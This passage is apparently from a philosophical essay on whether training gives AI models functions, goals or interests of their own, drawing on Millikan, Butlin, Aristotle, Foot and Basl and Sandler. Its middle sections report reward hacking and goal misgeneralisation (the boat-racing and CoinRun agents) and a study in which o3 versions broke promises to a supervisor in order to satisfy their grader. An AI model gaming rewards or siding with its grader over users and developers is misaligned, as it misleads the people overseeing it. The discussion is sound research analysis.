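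Their main argument is about later training. Developers often ask people to compare pairs of answers, then train the model to make the preferred answers more likely. If people prefer the more accurate answer, internal states that carry information about Paris, for example, will persist because that information makes the answers true. Whether those states succeed therefore depends on facts about Paris as well as on words.

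In *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, Grindrod (2024) doubts that language models have meaningful states of the kind that minds have. Grindrod finds it odd that a fairly marginal stage of training should determine whether a model has such states, when models are already impressive without it. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that how impressive a system is is a separate question from whether its states mean anything.

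They are right about that, but the later training is short, which raises another problem. The first stage may already have produced the states that track Paris. Griffiths proposed that the relevant period of selection must be long enough for a useless trait to start degenerating. Parameters that contribute nothing may barely change during a short second stage, so the states might have survived whether or not they helped. The argument is therefore most convincing for states that the later training changed.

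People can reward only what seems accurate to them, so a state that helps a model please them might have the function of tracking the truth or only of tracking what they will believe. Similarly, a frog's cells might have the function of detecting flies or only small dark things. In a later post on their paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that what a model's states represent may not match human concepts at all.

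Their argument about the first stage is more tentative and relies on Othello-GPT, a small model trained only to predict moves in written records of the board game Othello. Kenneth Li and colleagues could tell what was on each square of the board from the model's internal activity, with an error rate of 1.7 per cent. When researchers altered that activity to change the colour of a piece, the model predicted moves that suited the altered board. Training seems to have favoured internal states that track the board because they made the moves easier to predict.

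Unlike most text, though, Othello has a few exact rules. Other models have internal states that put historical events in roughly the right order. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, warns that a match between a model's internal states and the world is not enough for those states to represent the world. The model must also use the match to succeed at some task, and it is hard to see what task outside language a model could have if it only handles text. People's feedback on accuracy could provide one, which is a reason to put more weight on the later training.

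Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that this makes meaning depend on history. They deny that an untrained model's states would represent anything, even if it happened to start with exactly the parameters of a trained one. If a model went through only the first stage of training but happened to end up with the parameters of a fully trained model, its states would lack any functions that the fully trained model gained in the second stage. A downloaded copy of a trained model, however, descends from the original, so on Millikan's definition it keeps the original's functions.

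### From functions to goals

A heart has a function but does not pursue a goal. Butlin thinks the same is true of networks trained by supervised learning, where the training data supply the correct output for each input. AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, learned in this way to sort pictures into 1,000 categories. Its answer to one picture had no effect on which picture came next, so it could not learn to give an answer for the sake of what would follow.

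Reinforcement learning can do more when a program's actions change its situation. Suppose that a program has to enter an empty corridor to reach a coin worth 10 points. A method called Q-learning keeps an estimate, Q, of the total reward to expect after each action. After every action it corrects the estimate by a fraction of this error:

R + γQ(best next action) − Q(action just taken)

Here R is the immediate reward, and γ makes later rewards count for less. Suppose γ is 0.9, the fraction is one half, and every estimate starts at 0. The first time the program takes the coin, the game ends and its estimate for taking the coin rises to 5. The next time it enters the corridor, it gets no points, but the error is 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5, so its estimate for entering rises to 2.25. After enough repetitions, the program enters the corridor because entering leads to the coin.

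Butlin holds that a system is an agent and has a goal if it has learned to produce outputs because they lead to later reward. It still has the goal if engineers fix its parameters so that it no longer learns.

The softmax program that follows the replicator equation does not meet this standard. It faces the same options every time, whatever it does, and Butlin says systems for solving such problems are not generally agents. Learning therefore produces no goals in the case where it most exactly matches natural selection, because a goal requires some sensitivity to how one action leads to another.

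In 2022 Butlin argued that models trained only to predict text were not agents, because their outputs during training did not affect their later inputs. By the same standard, many of today's AI agents have goals, because developers also train them by reinforcement on long tasks, where editing a file changes what the model reads next.

Butlin's view is less convincing about imitation. Engineers could record what an agent does and use supervised learning to train a second network to do the same. Butlin says the second network would have no goals, because its training was not sensitive to the results of its actions. But it acts as it does because the first agent acted that way, and the first agent acted that way because doing so brought reward. Millikan allows customs to inherit functions through copying, so a defender of her theory could say that the second network inherits the first one's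 goal. This matters because developers often train small models on the outputs of larger ones.

### The agent that ran past the coin

In 2022, Lauro Langosco and colleagues reported an experiment with CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. They trained an agent by reinforcement learning on levels where the coin was always at the far right. When they moved the coin, the agent often ignored it and ran to the far right anyway.

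The designers meant the agent to get the coin, but its behaviour suggests that its goal is to reach the right-hand end. Although the agent did both in every successful training run, the game rewarded it for touching the coin and would have given it nothing for reaching the end of a level without one. Training therefore selected for getting the coin, just as the balls in Sober's toy fell because they were small and not because they were green. This means the agent makes a mistake when it runs past the coin.

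In that case selection favors what the designers wanted, but it can also favor something else. In 2016 OpenAI described an agent trained on a boat-racing game. The designers wanted the boat to do well in the race, but the game gave points for hitting targets along the course. The agent learned to circle in a lagoon, hitting the same few targets each time they reappeared.

| | What the designers wanted | What earned reward in training | What the agent did |
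|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun, with the coin moved | Reach the coin | Touching the coin | Ran to the right-hand end |
| Boat race | Do well in the race | Hitting targets | Circled and hit targets |

If selection determines an agent's goal, the CoinRun agent failed and the boat succeeded. This standard of success depends on neither the designers' wishes nor the agent's present behaviour. However, it does not predict behaviour, since the CoinRun agent will probably still run right on a new level.

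Butlin's account does not separate these cases as well as it could. It describes an agent's goal as greater reward over time, which applies equally to the boat, to the agent that runs right and to a better agent that follows the coin. Training, like the frog's evolution, contains a chain of useful effects. Running right brought the agent to the coin, touching the coin produced a reward, and the reward strengthened the tendency to run right. If we always pick the reward as the goal, every agent trained by reinforcement has the same goal.

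### Models that side with their grader

Some language models can think about the reward itself. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026) distinguishes reward-hacking, scoring well by unintended means, from reward-seeking, working out what would score well and acting on it. The boat was reward-hacking, but it had no concept of reward. A model that decides not to cheat on a programming test only because a grader might notice is reward-seeking, even though it does what its designers wanted.

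Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested for reward-seeking by separating what developers want from what is rewarded by the grader, the automatic process that scores a model's work. Langosco and colleagues had separated the coin from the right-hand end in much the same way. The researchers, from OpenAI and the testing organisation Apollo Research, took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in a run of reinforcement learning that included no safety training. They trained two copies of each version on invented documents. One copy's documents stated that the grader rewarded finishing tasks while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and the other's stated the reverse. The researchers used training instead of a prompt because the model might have disbelieved claims in a prompt or recognised a test.

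The copies then had to choose, in a programming task, between keeping a promise to a supervisor and finishing the work. A late version of o3 broke the promise 87 per cent of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing, and 9 per cent if it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For an early version the figures were 40 and 24 per cent, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. A model that followed OpenAI's leadership would have shown the opposite pattern. Across 14 programming tests, later versions also tended to side more with the grader over users and developers, while their preferences between other parties changed much less.

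When the grader rewards exactly what the developers want, a model that does the task for its own sake earns the same reward as one that does it to please the grader, so the history of training cannot distinguish them. Changing what the model believes about the grader shows which kind it is. The late version of o3 was at least partly guided by the grader's approval, whereas nothing suggests that the CoinRun agent had any beliefs about its reward. The test does not show whether o3 sought approval as an end or as a means to something else, and Højmark and colleagues' definition of reward-seeking deliberately covers both.

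Reinforcement learning does not always have this effect. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to reproduce the result with Olmo 3, an open model whose makers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, but did not find it.

### Why a trait spreads during training

The replicator equation also suggests that reward-seeking should spread when attempts that involve it earn more reward on average than attempts that don't. Let p be the share of a model's attempts that involve reward-seeking. In the simplest case, p changes at a rate of p(1 − p) times the first average minus the second. If the two averages are equal, reward-seeking does not spread, however often the attempts that involve it earn reward.

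Teun van der Weij and colleagues set out a more general framework in Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026). It describes quantitatively the training pressures that make a trait more common, so that researchers can identify which pressure is responsible and intervene on it. The team has tested the framework on several models and reinforcement learning methods.

*Physics of RL* uses a deliberately simple model, which its author likens to the replicator equation, to suggest that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely. If an AI system makes 1,000 attempts at one game, training can reinforce a trick that works only in that game on all 1,000. If the attempts are spread equally over 100 games, training can reinforce each game's own trick on only ten attempts, but all 1,000 can still reinforce the habit of working out what the grader rewards. The conclusion holds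 only if this habit gives some advantage and carries over from one game to another. The paper calls several of the model's assumptions unrealistic and proposes experiments to test them.

This complicates the obvious remedy for CoinRun, which is to vary the coin's position during training so that running right is no longer enough to earn the reward. A reward-seeking model would go to the coin wherever the designers put it. As Højmark and colleagues point out, training cannot penalise a model for seeking reward if it correctly predicts what the grader will reward. Varying the coin's position could therefore remove the goal of running right while encouraging the goal of seeking reward.

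In these analyses, the model's attempts also serve as the population that gradient descent seemed to lack. If one kind of attempt becomes more common, others must become less common. Natural selection is therefore a closer comparison for a model's behaviour than for the parts that produce it.

### Which senses of "intrinsic" a trained goal could meet

The case for goals that are independent of minds is strongest for trained goals. People chose how the boat-racing game awarded points, but nobody intended the boat to circle in a lagoon, and training favoured hitting targets whatever anyone thought about it. When people supply the rewards, their judgements affect which behaviour spreads, as the eyesight of bees affects which flowers spread, but people need not know or intend what the model ends up pursuing. This independence is less complete if trained functions come from the purpose of the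 learning method, as Butlin partly holds.

A goal learned through reinforcement learning also partly meets the "own source" sense. The boat found its strategy through its own attempts, whereas a bed contributes nothing to its purpose. But an outside program changed the boat's parameters after each batch of attempts, while an acorn turns its food into an oak by itself. In supervised learning the model contributes less, because the data already contain the correct outputs.

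Whether a system's goal belongs to its present make-up depends on what determines the goal. If training history determines it, an accidental duplicate of the CoinRun agent would have no goal, so it would make no mistake by running past the coin. If behaviour determines it, the duplicate would have the same goal as the original, which is to reach the right-hand end. The duplicate could still fail by falling into a pit on the way, but missing the coin would not be a failure for either agent.

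None of these accounts gives a reason to think that a trained goal is a goal in the "own benefit" sense. When a bird learns to peck at red pellets, the food both nourishes the bird and reinforces the pecking. For the CoinRun agent, the reward is only a number that the training program uses to adjust the agent's parameters. On Butlin's account, the agent has a goal because of how it learned, whether or not reaching the coin benefits the agent.

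## Whether having a function gives a thing a good of its own

The CoinRun agent may have a goal without benefiting from reaching it. Aristotle thought that people who perform the human function well, by doing well what human beings characteristically do, also live well. Philosophers still dispute this inference from function to benefit, and some have extended it to plants and even wheelbarrows.

### Aristotle's function argument

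Aristotle, in the *Nicomachean Ethics*, observes that people agree in calling the highest human good "happiness" but disagree about what happiness is. To make progress, he asks what the function of a human being is. His argument goes roughly as follows:

1. If something has a function, as a flute-player or a sculptor does, its good lies in performing that function well.
2. Human beings have a function. Carpenters and tanners have one, and so do eyes, hands and feet, so it would be strange if a human being had none.
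3. This function must be peculiar to human beings. Plants also feed and grow, and horses and oxen also perceive, which leaves activity guided by reason.
4. To perform an activity well is to perform it with the appropriate excellence, or virtue.
5. So the human good is activity of the soul in accordance with virtue, over a complete life.

The second step is hasty. A carpenter's function comes from a trade, and an eye's function is what it does for the animal, so neither is a reason to think that a whole human being is for anything. But Aristotle speaks of a "function or activity", and his argument requires only that human beings have a characteristic activity, not that anyone uses them for something.

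Wilkes (1980), in *The Good Man and the Good for Man in Aristotle's Ethics*, raises a difficulty for the third step. If the soul is the form of a human being, and that form includes the capacities for digestion, movement and sensation, then the human function should include them too. Being peculiar to human beings also does not make an activity good, since as far as we know only human beings forge signatures.

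The first step is the weakest, because "a good human being" and "good for a human being" mean different things. P. Glassen made this objection in 1957, and *Aristotle and Immoralism* (2005) notes that David Bostock seems to treat it as the most serious flaw in the *Ethics*, while other scholars are not bothered by it at all. A standard of performance measures how well something performs, not who gains from it. A good pack donkey, for example, carries heavy loads all day, but this does the donkey no good.

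On Wilkes's reading, the best man uses his reason to gain the best possible life for himself, so reasoning well tends to benefit the reasoner. This is plausible, but it leaves open what the best life contains. Korsgaard (2008) notes in *Aristotle's Function Argument* that Aristotle takes rational activity performed well to mean activity in accordance with virtue. That is a further claim, since a swindler can reason very well about how to get what he wants.

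### Oaks, bees and promises

In recent decades Michael Thompson and Philippa Foot have defended a broader version of Aristotle's idea, which starts from statements about how a kind of creature lives. *Natural Goodness and Natural Evil* (Millum 2006) explains how such statements differ from ordinary generalisations. "Human beings have 32 teeth" is true, although many people have fewer. It means more than that some human beings have 32 teeth, but not that all or most do. Thompson holds that if creatures of a kind have a feature in this sense, a member of the kind that lacks it is defective. On his view, lacking a sting is a defect in a worker bee but not in a wolf.

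Thompson thinks we need such statements even to recognise what a living thing is doing. Moosavi cites Thompson's example of cell division in *Neo-Aristotelian Naturalism and the Evolutionary Objection*. Cell division is reproduction in a bacterium but growth in a human being, and nothing in the dividing cell itself determines which it is.

Foot saw that Thompson's rule was too broad. Hearts make a thumping sound, but a silent heart that pumped well would not be defective. She therefore counted only features that play a part in the creature's life by helping it develop, maintain itself or reproduce. An oak needs deep, sturdy roots, so one with shallow roots is defective. A peacock's bright tail attracts mates, but Foot thought that the blue patch on a blue tit's head played no such part. In 1998 biologists reported that the patch reflects ultraviolet light, which birds can see, and that it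 seems to affect their choice of mates. The mistake does not undermine Foot's distinction, but it supports Millum's complaint that neither she nor Thompson explains how to find out which features have a function.

Foot judges the human will in the same way. People depend on one another and need a way to ensure that others do what they have agreed to do, so keeping promises is part of a good human life. They also need courage to face danger and protect what they value, so a person without it is defective, as an oak with shallow roots is. Courage is good in people even though it sometimes gets them killed, just as swiftness is good in deer even though a swift deer may run into a trap that a slower one would have missed.

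Foot's examples from social animals raise Glassen's objection again. One is a honeybee that finds nectar but does not dance to tell the others where it is. The hive loses food, but the bee itself may be no worse off. Foot has given a standard for being a good bee, not an account of what is good for the bee. Levy (2009), in *Philippa Foot's Theory of Natural Goodness*, accepts that Foot may have identified some sort of goodness, but argues that it cannot support the traditional virtues or a theory of what people have reason to do.

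### What selection favours

*Natural goodness, normativity, and naturalism* argues against critics who say that Foot needs species to have fixed essences and that evolution rules these out. Even if living things have functions, there is a more serious objection about what those functions serve.

FitzPatrick (2025), in *Evolutionary Biology and Appeals to Natural Teleology in Ethics*, argues that we need the history of selection to tell a function from a lucky benefit. Selection favours traits that spread copies of the genes behind them. Such traits often help the animal, but selection favours them only because that help spreads the genes. When a trait spreads the genes but harms the animal, selection still favours it. Male elephant seals, for example, fight for exclusive access to females, and the fights sometimes injure or kill them. Selection can also favour harming others. Male lions that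 take over a pride often kill the cubs, after which the mothers soon become fertile again.

Millum applies this reasoning to the virtues. Selection does not make deer as swift as possible, because longer legs and less fat also have disadvantages. Honesty also comes in degrees, so selection should favour a certain amount of it. Suppose two farmers share a field. Each gains 3 if both work and 1 if neither does. If only one works, the worker gains 0 and the other gains 5. One farmer works in the first season and then copies what the other did the season before. Over ten seasons, the other farmer gains 30 by always working and only 14 by never working, but does best, with 32, by working for nine seasons and shirking in the tenth. With a stranger whom the farmer will never meet again, shirking gains more from the start.

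If selection shaped human conduct in this way, a well-functioning person would keep promises to neighbours but break promises to strangers when nobody would find out. We might then have to criticise people for being kind to strangers. Millum concludes that good functioning and moral goodness are different, not that we should revise our morals. Tim Lewens and other philosophers have also criticised Foot's view on evolutionary grounds.

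Scientists dispute many claims about what selection favoured in human beings, especially claims about violence, but the objection does not depend on any one of them. As Moosavi points out, we do not think biologists could discover that justice is not a virtue. If we are right, having helped our ancestors to reproduce can't be what makes a trait a virtue.

### What reproduction is for

Foot expected this objection. She held that a feature's function is the part it plays in the lives of individuals at a certain time, whereas whether it is an adaptation depends on the history of the species. Micah Lott, who defends her, adds that she can exclude lucky benefits without mentioning selection, because such benefits are not part of the creature's characteristic life cycle.

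Peter Woodford, a philosopher who has compared the two sides, shows how they differ by asking what reproduction is for. A peacock displays his tail to attract a mate, and mating leads to offspring. Some Darwinians hold that everything else an animal does is ultimately for reproducing or spreading its genes. Thompson and Foot treat reproduction as one vital activity among others. On their view, we can say that warblers fly south at the end of summer to find insects without adding that they eat insects in order to breed. Woodford prefers this view, arguing that biology doesn't need an ultimate purpose, that an animal can function well without ever breeding, and that reproduction itself serves no further purpose.

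Woodford is right that explanations by purpose can stop before they reach reproduction, which weakens FitzPatrick's claim that organisms are organised ultimately towards spreading their genes. A selected-effects theorist such as Millikan can agree with Woodford, because she can say that hearts are for pumping without saying that animals are for anything. But Woodford's point does not answer Millum's objection, which is about how much honesty selection favoured, not what honesty is ultimately for.

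Foot's defenders also have to say what makes something part of a creature's characteristic life. Frequency can't be the test, since most acorns never become oaks. If the test is whether something helps creatures of that kind maintain themselves and reproduce, then fighting belongs to the life of a male elephant seal, and killing cubs may belong to the life of a male lion. Moosavi accepts that the seals' fights may be part of their flourishing in Foot's sense, which is living the life characteristic of their kind. This position is consistent, but "flourishing" then no longer means what is good for the seal in the ordinary sense.

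Lott treats human beings differently because we characteristically live by reasoning about what to do. On Lott's view, we therefore need practical wisdom, rather than zoology, to know what belongs to a good human life. That rules out cruelty as part of the standard, however common it has been. But Moosavi argues that a standard based on biology may conflict with morality, while one based on a wise person's judgement is moral from the start, so it is unclear what makes it natural.

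Moosavi thinks Foot's defenders could answer the objection by showing that biologists need the idea of flourishing to understand plants and animals. Even if biologists do need it, an oak's flourishing would not explain why courage is good. We value courage because of what it lets people protect, and we would still have reason to value it if most people were cowards.

### Maples and wheelbarrows

Acid rain seems bad for a sugar maple even if nobody cares about the tree and the tree feels nothing. The philosophers John Basl and Ronald Sandler try to explain this by selection. They distinguish having an interest in something from taking an interest in it, which requires a mind, and argue as follows:

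1. The maple has its parts because of what such parts did for its ancestors.
2. The maple is therefore directed towards ends.
3. Anything directed towards ends has a good of its own, which consists in what helps it to reach them.
4. So the maple has a good of its own.

The same reasoning applies to artifacts. People chose a wheelbarrow's handles for what they do, so the wheelbarrow too is directed towards an end and therefore has a good of its own. Anyone who rejects this conclusion must deny either that such a history gives a thing ends or that having ends is enough for having a good. Basl and Sandler accept the conclusion, but add that a thing can have a good of its own without anyone having a duty to promote it.

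An obvious reply is that a wheelbarrow's ends are ours. Basl and Sandler answer that this confuses where an end comes from with whose end it is. Parents might bring up a child to want to be a musician, but the wish would still be the child's. People bred sheep for their wool, but a broken leg is still bad for the sheep. Basl, in *Nothing Good Will Come from Giving up on Aetiological Accounts of Teleology*, also points to organisms that biologists design, which are both artifacts and living things. These cases show that something can have a good of its own even if its ends come from outside. They do not show that having ends is enough, because the child has wishes and the sheep can feel pain, while the wheelbarrow can neither wish nor feel.

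Moosavi, in *The Function Argument for Ascribing Interests*, objects to the inference from having a function to having a good of one's own. In an example from the philosopher Mark Bedau, a stick floating down a river catches against a rock and creates a backwash that holds it there, but staying there does the stick no good. Even when a thing has a real end, it may not be the one that benefits. A heart is for pumping blood, and this benefits the animal, but we need not suppose that the heart has interests.

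Moosavi proposes that calling something a function assumes that someone or something benefits from it. We benefit from what a car does. An oak's roots would have their function even if nothing outside the oak gained from them, so the oak itself must benefit. This distinguishes oaks from cars, but it also means that function can't give the oak its good, because the roots have a function only if the oak already has a good. Moosavi accepts this and does not claim to derive the oak's good from anything more basic.

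The proposal also has trouble with a kind of gene Millum mentions, which gets into more than its share of an animal's sperm or eggs. Selection favours this effect even when it harms the animal, so Moosavi would have to say either that the gene benefits or that the effect is not a function.

### Does a trained model have interests?

If training gives models functions as selection gives them to organisms, Basl and Sandler's argument applies to trained models too. The CoinRun agent would have an interest in touching coins, and AlexNet would have an interest in labelling pictures correctly.

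Under Basl's later, narrower definition, which Moosavi quotes, a plant or other organism that lacks feeling has an end only if that end was selected for among individuals in an ancestral population. Gradient descent usually adjusts a single model, so it doesn't fit this definition. But developers also compare versions of a model and keep the best, and Basl and Sandler count deliberate choice by people as a kind of selection. Someone who thinks a history of selection is enough to give a maple interests has little reason to deny them to a model.

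Interests based only on ends would be very unlike ordinary ones. Suppose developers train a program to erase itself when it finishes a job, by rewarding versions that try to do so. On this view, erasing itself would be good for the program, and restoring it from a backup might be bad for it. The function of a honeybee's sting is to defend the hive, but few people would infer that the death it causes is good for the bee. Basl can accept such odd results because he thinks these interests generally have no moral importance, in machines or plants. It is simpler to say that training can give a program a standard of success without making success good for it.

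An alternative is to say that a thing has a good of its own only if it maintains itself. Heylighen treats self-maintenance as the source of what is good or bad for a living thing. On this view, the thing benefits from its own activity, as an oak does when it takes up water. That was not true of the heart or the wheelbarrow. Basl and Sandler object that computers also protect themselves, for instance by speeding up a fan when they get hot. This is a minor exception, since people build, power and repair the computer.

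A better objection, from Moosavi, is that a system can cause its own survival without that survival being good for it. A defender could reply that when we say water is good for an oak, we mean only that water helps keep the oak alive. That fits how gardeners talk, but it makes having a good of one's own a rather modest property. Present models would lack it, but a future system that maintained itself might have it, even if it felt nothing.

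Peter Singer and Joel Feinberg hold the stricter view that only beings that can suffer or enjoy things have interests, so talk of what is good for a tree is at best a figure of speech. Basl and Sandler's distinction between having an interest in something and taking an interest in it partly answers this. Sailors had an interest in getting vitamin C long before anyone had heard of it. But sailors with scurvy were in pain and wanted to live, so their case does not show that something incapable of caring about anything can have interests.

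If Singer and Feinberg are right, function has little to do with having a good of one's own. An elephant seal's wound from a fight is bad for it because it hurts, even if selection favoured fighting. Swampman could have a good from his first moment, if he is conscious, although selection gave him no functions. A rising reward would not show that anything was going well for a trained model, because a model that could suffer might suffer while doing exactly what its training had rewarded.
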